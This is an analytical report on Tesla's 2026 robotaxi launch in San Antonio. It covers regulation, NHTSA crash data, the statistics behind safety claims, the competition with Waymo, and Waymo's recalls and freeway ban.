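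Federal officials are also working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). IT之家 reports that NHTSA has run pilot tests with several companies at intersections, using movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians. Such a standard would apply to both Model Y robotaxis and Cybercabs.

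### California's permits

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a driverless service to the public. A second agency must approve carrying passengers. In April 2025, Tesla told that agency that the software in its Bay Area cars was a level 2 system, according to Mathews. A year later, Tesla certified a level 4 system in Texas. The software had changed by then, and Mathews notes that Tesla may have described the Bay Area system cautiously to stay within its California permits.

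### Light rules or strict ones

The best argument for keeping cities out of robotaxi regulation is how close together they are. Alamo Heights, Olmos Park and several other small cities lie within San Antonio's built-up area, and a robotaxi driving north from downtown could pass through more than one in a few minutes. If each set its own speed cap or required its own permit, running a service would be difficult and riders would gain little.

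If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, slow approval means more injuries. It also delays the independence they can give people who can't drive. Jose Martinez, a blind accessibility specialist at the nonprofit Vibrant Works, said in a statement for Waymo's San Antonio launch that the service gave him "a level of autonomy that I've never experienced before".

The safety argument holds only for companies whose cars are safer, and the Texas application doesn't identify those companies because one with millions of driverless miles submits the same statements as one with none. Nevada requires its regulator to use more judgment. Commissioners there voted on Tesla's application in August and attached conditions to the approval (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026).

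Some Austin officials want tighter rules. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), McElearney of the Austin Fire Department calls for "dynamic" certification and more authority for first responders to take control of the cars. Certification that companies must renew would suit this technology better than a permanent authorization, because the software changes so often. Tesla didn't need a new authorization from Texas to move its fleet from V14 to V15, although the update replaced much of the driving system.

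The ambulance incident in Austin shows why firefighters want more control. During the response to a deadly shooting at a bar, a police officer had to get into the Waymo and drive it out of the way, which took a few minutes. Officials said the delay didn't significantly hinder the response, but council member Zo Qadri told a committee meeting that innovation must not "come at the expense of safety" (Texas Public Radio, 2026). An officer could also drive one of San Antonio's Model Ys out of the way, but not a Cybercab.

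## What the crash records show

NHTSA keeps the main public record of robotaxi crashes in the US. The record comes from its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The latest detailed count of Tesla's crashes runs through September 2026 and covers no driving in San Antonio, so the evidence has to come from Tesla's other cities.

### Which crashes companies must report

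NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order, took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's first rides in Austin. Its strictest rules apply to any system designed for level 3 automation or above, even when a safety operator is aboard.

The order covers a crash if the software was engaged at any moment from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The company must therefore report a crash even if an operator grabbed the wheel at the last second. If the robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, the company has to report that too, even though the robotaxi didn't hit anything.

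The deadline depends on how bad the crash was:

- Within five days of learning about it, if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user.
- By the 15th of the following month, if the crash probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Cheaper damage also counts if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

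Tesla doesn't have to report a crash in which another driver taps a parked robotaxi and does $400 of damage, but it does have to report one with the same damage if the robotaxi hit the other vehicle. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The monthly rule doesn't apply to level 2 systems, which Tesla told California in 2025 that its Bay Area cars used. If Tesla still classifies them that way, it doesn't have to report a crash in San Francisco that only dents a fender, but it would have to report one in San Antonio.

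NHTSA publishes the reports as data files. A company can ask the agency to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, a short written account of what happened. Until 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its reports confidential, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The narrative matters most because the other fields can show that a car hit a fence, but not that a person was driving it remotely from an office.

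The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, complains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that this makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, so anyone counting crashes needs to remove duplicates first.

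### Tesla's crashes through September

The most detailed recent count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of Tesla who works from NHTSA's data. The count covers July 2025 through September 2026.

| | Safety monitor aboard | No safety operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 19 | 24 | 43 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | 1 | 3 |
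| Injury crashes involving a hospital | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first crashes without an operator appeared in May 2026. There were three a month through July, then nine in August and six in September.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) also gives a total of more than 40 crashes. Eight involved Cybercabs, of which four were fully driverless and four were test versions with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor. One of the eight, a 5 mph crash in Austin, sent someone to a hospital. The report lists the injuries from another, at 53 mph, as unknown. Motorhead's table may not include all the supervised Cybercabs, so the number of injury crashes could be slightly higher than three. Neither source reports a death.

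Many of the crashes were minor, and some were plainly another driver's fault. A car rear-ended one Cybercab in traffic. Another robotaxi touched an SUV at 0.4 mph. Some recorded crashes can be little more than a rough ride. In September, a Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later said they had sought medical care. NHTSA's records list that as a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. This may well be the one driverless injury crash in Motorhead's count.

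The narratives show a more specific weakness in Tesla's remote driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote worker took control, sped up to 8 mph and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote worker drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third remote worker hit a stump in Houston, according to ArenaEV. Motorhead now counts five crashes under remote driving. It found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff advise the software instead of driving. In two of the five Tesla reports, the field for who was driving omitted the remote worker, who was mentioned only in the narrative.

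Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph, which limits the damage, but remote workers evidently still can't see the curb well. Loynds writes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would only include takeovers that did. Five crashes would be a fair record for 5,000 takeovers and a dreadful one for 50. Tesla declined to tell Markey how often remote workers move the cars.

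Motorhead also calls it odd that Tesla reported its software as engaged in all five cases. The 30-second rule could explain that, at least where the remote worker had just taken over.

### Federal investigations

NHTSA has two open reviews of the robotaxis, an audit of the Cybercab's certification and a review of a school-zone petition. Neither review began because of a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the form that opened the petition review, covers an estimated 1,000 cars and lists no crashes, injuries or deaths.

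The larger investigation into FSD in poor visibility covers only owners' cars, but a finding that the cameras miss hazards in fog or glare would also cast doubt on the robotaxis' safety.

### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla describes its record more favorably. In July, Elluswamy told investors that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without safety operators and with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). The mileage has grown quickly since.

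| Date (2026) | Miles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | More than 380,000 | Rides without safety operators, from Tesla |
| 3 September | 1 million | The same |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | Driverless miles, from Motorhead |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | Tesla's first robotaxi safety report |
| 2 December | 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, from Tesla |

Dow (2026) reported the September figure in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. The latest figure is the hardest to use because Tesla posted it on X without details, and Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it may include supervised driving or even testing.

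Tesla didn't define "notable". By Motorhead's count, the driverless cars had at least six reportable crashes by the end of June and up to nine by the end of July, so Tesla didn't count between six and nine crashes in roughly 380,000 miles as notable. For some of them, that is reasonable. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reviewed the reports for mid-June to mid-July and found two incidents. In both, a human driver hit an empty, stationary Tesla.

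But the company chose which crashes to leave out, and listeners couldn't check its choices. "Notable incidents" also might not include mistakes that don't cause crashes, such as running a red light, speeding past a school or stopping on a railroad crossing. Such mistakes are much more common than crashes and would show sooner whether the software was improving.

The October safety report used clearer categories. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbags opening and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written summary. Using police data, Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes in which airbags opened over the same distance.

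Tesla's count of zero injuries seems to conflict with its report to NHTSA a month earlier, which listed an injury from the Dallas pothole incident. Tesla may have counted only injuries it had confirmed, or may not have considered the incident a crash.

DoNews also says the mileage came from seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, and in California Tesla's cars have drivers. Still, the 3.1 million miles can't include all the miles driven with operators. Tesla had driven 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, at least 2 million of them with someone in a front seat. Those 2 million and the nearly 2 million driverless miles through September add up to about 4 million. Most of the 3.1 million miles were therefore probably driverless.

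### How many miles it takes

A clean record over a short distance proves very little. To put a number on it, suppose crashes of some kind happen at random at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then:

P(no crashes) = e^(−r × n)

The 95% upper limit is the crash rate at which the chance of a clean record is 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives r × n = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one crash would have been more than 95%.

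If a fleet has no injury crashes in 380,000 miles, the upper limit on its injury crash rate is about 8 per million miles. After a million miles without one, the limit is 3 per million. According to Waymo, human drivers in the parts of Austin where it operates have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. So even if nobody had been hurt in Tesla's first 380,000 driverless miles, the cars could still have been more than twice as dangerous as human drivers. Human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash about 29% of the time.

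A fleet must drive far more miles to rule out the human rate for rarer crashes. The table shows how many miles this takes at 95% confidence. The first three rates are Waymo's figures for human drivers in Austin, and the last is the approximate national death rate.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none | Miles needed with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million | 1.5 million |
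| Airbag opens in the car itself | 1.95 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million | 28 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 395 million |

These distances are enough to show that robotaxis are safer than human drivers only if the fleet has almost no crashes. If robotaxis had 20% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a worthwhile improvement, Tesla would need around 20 million miles to have a fair chance of showing it.

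Tesla's later figures include no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its injury crash rate at about 1 per million miles. Counting the Dallas pothole incident raises the limit to 1.5, and adding the Austin Cybercab crash raises it to 2. All three limits are below the 2.9 per million miles implied by Tesla's own estimate for human drivers. Tesla therefore has some evidence that its driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do, provided its mileage is right, its reports are complete and its human estimate suits the roads it uses. Its cars have driven far too few miles to support any conclusion about deaths.

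The formula also assumes the rate stays steady. Tesla has changed its software, cities, hours and cars during those miles, so a million miles on V14 in Austin is limited evidence about V15 in San Antonio.

### Are Tesla's cars worse than human drivers?

The best-known comparisons make Tesla look much worse than human drivers. In February, Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, with a human average of one every 500,000. On that basis, Tesla's cars crashed eight times as often. Tesla says the average American has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which lowers the ratio to about four, the figure in the headline of Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*. All of those Tesla cars carried safety monitors for almost the whole period.

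The eightfold figure appears to compare crashed vehicles with crashes. According to Waymo, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with the per-vehicle figure. The 500,000 miles in Fortune's comparison looks like the per-crash figure.

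Both ratios also compare different kinds of crash, because Tesla has to report minor ones, such as hitting a pole at 3 mph, that human drivers usually don't report. IIHS reviewed 736 robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police.

If the same 22% share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would count, or roughly one every 380,000 miles, which is slightly better than the human average. But NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of many trivial scrapes, so the share today should be higher. If it were 50%, Tesla's cars would crash almost twice as often as people. I don't think anyone outside Tesla can currently estimate the share much more precisely, although someone could try by reading the unredacted narratives.

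Based on Tesla's mileage, its driverless cars had nine crashes in roughly half a million miles by the end of July, then 15 in about 1.5 million miles in August and September. The rate fell from one crash every 56,000 miles to one every 100,000. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be luck. Motorhead cites the jump in crashes in August to argue that the robotaxis are getting worse, but there is even less support for that than for an improvement.

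### Waymo's analysis

Waymo has far more data than Tesla. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
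|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The reduction varies greatly by crash type. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. A car can be hit from behind even if it never runs a red light, and in front-to-rear collisions Waymo had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

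To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where the company operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then divide the police figure by 0.68 to adjust for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

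The last step accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose a city's dense center has 6 injury crashes per million miles and its suburbs have 2. If people do a fifth of their driving in the center, the city average is 2.8. A taxi service that does 70% of its driving there should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. Waymo weights each area's crash rate by the miles its cars drive there, which justifiably makes its record look better than a comparison with the citywide average would.

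Researchers at Waymo described the method in three papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The latest paper covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo now applies the method to nearly five times as many. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the NHTSA reports it counts, so that others can repeat the calculation.

IIHS independently analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles through 2024, using its own method. It judged case by case which crashes a person would have reported, and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes overall, but the sample was small and came from soon after Waymo began there. Waymo's own Austin figures now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes.

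One remaining objection is that "human drivers" includes drunk, exhausted and texting ones, so beating the average is a low standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver, and Waymo says no public data exist to compare the two.

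Another objection is that Waymo can't match its benchmark by hour, because the traffic counts are annual averages, and crash rates are higher late at night. None of its five areas gets much snow. The 32% correction is also a national estimate, although reporting habits differ between cities. These problems could move the result by some percentage points in either direction, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than five to one, especially since serious crashes show an even bigger reduction without that correction.

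Death rates are still hard to assess, even for Waymo. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so that distance is only just long enough for a record of no deaths to be meaningful. Waymo addresses this by grouping deaths with serious injuries.

### Comparing the two companies

Tesla's crash record does not show that its robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's. Tesla had one or two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles it would have had about two. But the same record would also be unsurprising for a fleet twice as dangerous as Waymo's, and the conditions differed in nearly every respect.

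Tesla's service areas are large and include many suburbs, where crashes are less common, while Waymo's miles are concentrated in busier districts. For most of the period, Tesla also closed its service by 10 or 11 p.m. and sometimes stopped for rain, avoiding some of the most dangerous driving. Each company should therefore have its own human benchmark, but no one outside Tesla can calculate Tesla's unless the company publishes where and when its cars drive.

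Waymo counts only miles without a human driver, while Tesla either combines miles driven with and without a safety operator or doesn't specify which it counts. Dividing driverless crashes by all 10 million "autonomous" miles would make Tesla's cars look several times safer than dividing by the driverless miles alone.

The companies also differ in which crashes they count. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because the police data it uses for human drivers also exclude them. Comparing Tesla's raw NHTSA count with Waymo's benchmark would be unfair to Tesla, since some of Tesla's crashes involve parked cars.

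Tesla could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its monthly driverless mileage for each city and a list of the crashes behind each claim. It could use Waymo's downloadable data as a template. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is strong, while the evidence for Tesla's is so far encouraging on injuries but thin.

### San Antonio so far

No public data yet show whether Tesla's robotaxis have crashed in San Antonio. Tesla has until 15 December to report any minor crash it learned about in November. It must report a serious one within five days, but NHTSA takes longer to publish the reports. Its mid-August data covered crashes up to mid-July, so the first San Antonio entries could appear in mid-December, and there will probably be few. A police report or a resident's video might appear sooner.

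If Tesla has 20 cars in the city and each drives 150 miles a day, they would have covered roughly 78,000 miles by 4 December. Tesla's driverless cars elsewhere have had about one reportable crash every 83,000 miles. At that rate, the San Antonio cars would on average have had about one crash by then, with a 39% chance of none. Finding one minor crash or none in the December data would therefore not indicate whether the service is safe.

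The injury crash rate will take longer to establish. If the cars had no injury crashes in 78,000 miles, the upper limit on their rate would be 38 per million miles, more than ten times the human rate. If San Antonio's streets are about as dangerous as Austin's, those 20 cars would need about ten months without an injury crash to show a lower rate than human drivers, and a fleet of 100 would need about two.

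The cars may also face harder conditions than those in Tesla's earlier figures. By 19 November Tesla had begun offering rides around the clock in all its cities, according to Loynds. If that includes San Antonio, its cars now drive there when the bars close and the streets are darkest. Tesla has very few driverless miles at those hours anywhere.

Waymo can't fill the gap either, because its published analysis doesn't yet include San Antonio.

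## The competition with Waymo

Waymo had been working in San Antonio for eighteen months when Tesla opened there. It began testing on the city's streets in May 2025, gave rides to its employees that November and accepted the first invited members of the public on 24 February 2026. It started with "dozens" of cars covering about 60 square miles, less than a quarter of the area on Tesla's map.

Waymo lost much of that head start after two floods. In April, high water stranded an empty Waymo near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, and on the 20th another empty car ended up in Salado Creek. Waymo stopped carrying passengers. In mid-May its cars were still driving around the city without riders, and Navarro and Clayton described the pause as Waymo's longest there so far. Customers could ride again by 17 September, according to Karlis's *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (2026).

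Waymo carried no passengers in San Antonio for about 150 of the 258 days between its first public rides there and Tesla's launch. It therefore had less than four months' experience carrying the public in the city when Tesla arrived, although its cars had driven there for much longer.

Waymo introduced airport trips only a few days before the April flood, according to CultureMap San Antonio, and stopped them when it suspended the service. In September people still had to join a waiting list to ride. Waymo dropped the list on 14 October, 26 days before Tesla launched. It announced that day in *From the road* (2026), a series of short company posts, that anyone in San Antonio could download the app and book a ride, including to the airport.

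Waymo seems to follow roughly the same sequence in each Texas city. In Dallas, it also began with an interest list in February and opened to everyone in August, when it was still testing empty cars at the Love Field airport terminals and was about to start testing them on the freeways. The August entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) calls driverless freeway testing "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". Waymo offered airport rides sooner in San Antonio, but it has never offered freeway rides there.

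Waymo most recently added accounts for teenagers, who have been able to book San Antonio rides on their own since 2 December, according to *San Antonio teens can now open their own Waymo accounts* (Dutta, 2026).

### The two services side by side

| In San Antonio | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Public rides | By invitation from 24 February 2026, for everyone from 14 October | From 9 November 2026 |
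| Map | About 59 square miles | About 274 square miles, with perhaps 162 to 214 usable |
| Fleet | A few dozen cars in September | Unknown |
| Hours | Unconfirmed; around the clock in Waymo's older markets | From 5 a.m. at launch; possibly around the clock since mid-November |
| Airport | Yes | No |
| Freeways | No | Unknown |
| Fares | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safety operators | None | Probably none, but unconfirmed |

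The Waymo map figure comes from Robotaxi Tracker by way of Schock, and the fleet figure from CultureMap San Antonio.

Tesla's service is better for someone who lives in the northern suburbs, if a car is available, while Waymo's is better for a visitor who flies in and stays downtown. For a trip that both companies cover, the number of cars per square mile matters most, and Waymo probably has more. If Waymo's fleet of "a few dozen" means 36 cars, it has one for every 1.6 square miles. Tesla would need about 167 cars to match that across its whole service area, far more than it has started with anywhere else.

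Fares would be the easiest missing information to collect. Tesla's and Waymo's apps both quote a price before the rider commits, so one person with two phones could compare quotes for the same ten trips at once. They would need to repeat this at different times of day, since prices can rise with demand. A lower Tesla fare wouldn't prove that Tesla's costs are lower, because either company may be selling rides at a loss to attract customers.

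### Two ways to build a taxi business

Waymo does most of its work before it carries its first customer. It surveys the streets, tests with employees and then opens to the public a few thousand people at a time, in a zone small enough for its fleet to serve well. Waymo buys its cars from carmakers such as Jaguar and fits them with its own lidar, radar, cameras and computers. A Toyota fleet is due in 2027.

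Tesla launches with a large service area and few cars, then adds more cars later. It builds the vehicles itself, with the same cameras as its ordinary cars, and does little local preparation.

Mapping isn't a hard limit on Waymo's expansion, although supporters of Tesla's approach often argue that it makes Waymo too slow to cover the country. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was adding that area within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. That is close to the size of Tesla's entire San Antonio map. Waymo presumably prepared those streets months ahead, so the week's total overstates its usual speed. Waymo's San Antonio zone was no larger in November than in February, which appears to support the argument about mapping, but the flood and the small local fleet explain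 the lack of growth at least as well.

Neither Tesla nor Waymo publishes what it spends per robotaxi or per mile. Musk said in 2024, before Tesla had started mass-producing the Cybercab, that it should cost less than $30,000. Outside estimates of a Waymo's cost vary widely, and most predate its current, simpler set of sensors.

Each extra $50,000 in the price of a robotaxi adds about $1.70 to the cost of a ride, if the car gives rides at Waymo's average rate for five years. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, an article in Fortune. Its recall filings in November covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, so each car gives about 16 rides a day, or about 29,000 in five years.

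That is a real disadvantage on a $12 trip, but how busy the cars are can outweigh it. Suppose a Waymo costs $80,000 and a Cybercab costs $30,000, and both last five years:

| | Rides per day | Cost of the car per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 16 | $2.74 |
| Cybercab | 16 | $1.03 |
| Cybercab | 8 | $2.05 |
| Cybercab | 5 | $3.29 |

The $80,000 figure is only an illustration. The table shows that Tesla loses its price advantage if its cars sit idle or spend the day driving without passengers, and both are more likely when a few cars serve 274 square miles.

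The cost of preparing a city, by contrast, falls per ride as the fleet grows. If surveying and testing San Antonio cost Waymo $5 million (again a made-up figure), a fleet of 50 cars giving about 1.5 million rides over five years would need to earn $3.40 a ride to cover it. With 500 cars it would be 34 cents. Waymo therefore needs big fleets in the cities it enters, and it has little reason to enter a town that could keep only twenty cars busy. Tesla could in principle serve that town just by redrawing the boundary of its service area.

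If cameras turn out to be good enough, Tesla wins, because it could build robotaxis faster than anyone else, sell rides for less and enter places that Waymo would never survey. There are already signs of the production advantage. Waymo's flood recall in May covered up to 3,791 cars, according to ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), so Waymo has added about 700 cars in six months, or a little over 100 a month. Tesla added more than 1,000 Cybercabs to the Texas list in under three months. It clearly has enough cars, though many of those Cybercabs hadn't carried a rider by late November.

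Waymo wins if a camera-only system stays noticeably less safe, or if Tesla needs many more years to show otherwise. Waymo would also benefit if the public demands that robotaxis be safer than the average human driver. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT's AgeLab who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that to expand, robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" than people. Waymo can at least use its crash data to argue that its cars are much safer than human drivers, while Tesla's driverless record is still too short to support that claim. Waymo's sensors are also likely to become cheaper, which would weaken Tesla's main advantage.

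Both companies could also survive, since a passenger can keep two apps on a phone at no cost, as many people do with Uber and Lyft. But the second company in a city can't easily survive with a fleet so small that riders stop checking its app.

### Tesla's targets and results

Musk has been forecasting a large robotaxi fleet since 2019. The forecasts that have come due look like this:

| Forecast | Due | Result |
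|---|---|---|
| More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
| Robotaxi rides available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in Austin and the Bay Area only |
| At least 500 cars in Austin | End of 2025 | About 42, by Electrek's count |
| More than 1,000 cars in the Bay Area | End of 2025 | Around 130, all with drivers |
| Seven more metropolitan areas | End of June 2026 | Two on time, three by 20 July, five by 21 July |

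The last forecast was much closer than the fleet forecasts for Austin and the Bay Area, which Tesla missed by factors of about twelve and eight. Tesla is reasonably good at opening cities but poor at putting many cars in them. The number of active cars therefore deserves more weight than the number of cities in judging the next announcement, particularly since Tesla can open a city with two cars, as it did in Houston.

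Tesla may also have had a sensible reason for missing the fleet forecasts. It could have put 500 Model Ys on Austin's streets in 2025, because its factory just outside the city makes that many in about a day. It chose not to, presumably because each car would have needed a monitor or because the software wasn't ready. That was safer than meeting the forecast, but the forecast was still bad.

Tesla presented its progress confidently around the time of its third-quarter results in October 2026. It published its first robotaxi safety report on October 18. Musk then declared victory over Waymo in Austin, and by October 28 Tesla had named four new markets, including San Antonio.

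Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, and that Musk called it no contest. It is an achievement for a service that had perhaps a dozen cars without monitors there in April. But it was a single week in Tesla's home city, where Tesla's map is also much larger. The total includes miles driven empty to reach riders, so completed rides would be a better measure. Lambert notes that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

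Investors expect much more from robotaxis than Tesla has delivered so far. ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla shares, forecast in 2024 that robotaxis would account for nearly 90% of Tesla's value by 2029. ARK is among Tesla's most optimistic shareholders, but even cautious investors can't explain the share price by car sales alone. Tesla had driven 2.4 million paid robotaxi miles by the end of June 2026. At a generous $2 a mile, those miles would have brought in less than $5 million over the first year, compared with Tesla's total annual revenue of more than $90 billion.

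The San Antonio launch matters more to Tesla's investors than its likely revenue would suggest, because Tesla's valuation depends on its software working in many cities, and each new city is evidence that it does. This also gives Tesla a motive to launch early, with few cars and a large service area. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so Waymo is under less pressure to impress shareholders with each new city, though it does need to justify years of losses.

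### National scale

Nationally, Waymo's fleet and weekly mileage are several times larger than Tesla's. Robotaxi Tracker counts more than 4,000 Waymos, which is consistent with the 4,488 in the recall filings. When Tesla launched in San Antonio, the tracker counted 666 Teslas, including retired cars. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Tesla describes its service as unsupervised in eight cities.

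The fleets differ in size by a factor of about 6.7 and in weekly miles by a factor of about 7, so the average Tesla drives roughly as far as the average Waymo, or farther if many of the 666 are out of use. The comparison is crude because the two figures are two weeks apart and volunteers miss some cars. Still, it suggests that Tesla's active cars are fairly busy and that the gap between the companies is mostly due to fleet size. Tesla could close that gap quickly if it trusted its software enough to send out the Cybercabs it has already built.

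San Antonio is a minor market for both Tesla and Waymo. In its October post, Waymo said it had welcomed hundreds of thousands of riders across San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but it didn't give a figure for each city. Waymo had been carrying passengers in San Antonio for roughly 80 days by then, and 36 cars giving 16 rides a day each would have given fewer than 50,000 rides in that time. In Dallas, Waymo had nearly 150,000 riders between February and early August. Waymo also finds customers through Uber's app in Austin, while in San Antonio people must install Waymo's own app.

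### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's size hasn't protected it from embarrassing mistakes. Its recalls since the end of 2025 are:

| Filed | Cars | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Several thousand | Passing stopped school buses | Software update, but the cars kept doing it |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing for a flooded lane without stopping | Route limits at once, new software by September |
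| June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | Driving into closed freeway work zones | Pause in freeway rides until late July |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and driving on | None by 30 November; cars stay off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, finished on 6 November |

The first remedy may have failed. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymos over the school buses, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are still examining a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

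The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A police officer was directing traffic at an intersection, and the Waymo followed the officer's signals, but then something briefly blocked its view. The car apparently behaved as if the instruction had ended, whereas a human driver would remember that the officer was there.

All of these problems involve a temporary change to an otherwise familiar road. A prepared map shows where the lanes are, but not that a crew closed one at 10 p.m. or that the creek rose an hour ago. Lidar can detect a row of cones, but the software still has to interpret them. Waymo's extra equipment therefore gives it little advantage here, and Tesla should expect the same kinds of failure as its mileage grows.

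### The freeway ban

Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in California since November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones, and it paused freeway rides nationwide. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the June recall followed more than a dozen such incidents, some involving cars that had driven past closed ramps. Freeway rides began to return in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

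The fix didn't last. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Another Waymo moved onto the shoulder to try to pass them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

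California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on the 17th. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the California order doesn't cover. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service on the 18th because of flooding from a storm. Waymo filed the two recalls on the 19th.

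Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Eleven incidents in forty days, after a recall meant to stop them, are a pattern, which makes it hard to accept Waymo's statement to reporters that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also said that nobody was hurt. Eleven is still a small number for a fleet of more than 4,000 cars, and a company with Tesla's mileage might have had only one or two and noticed nothing unusual.

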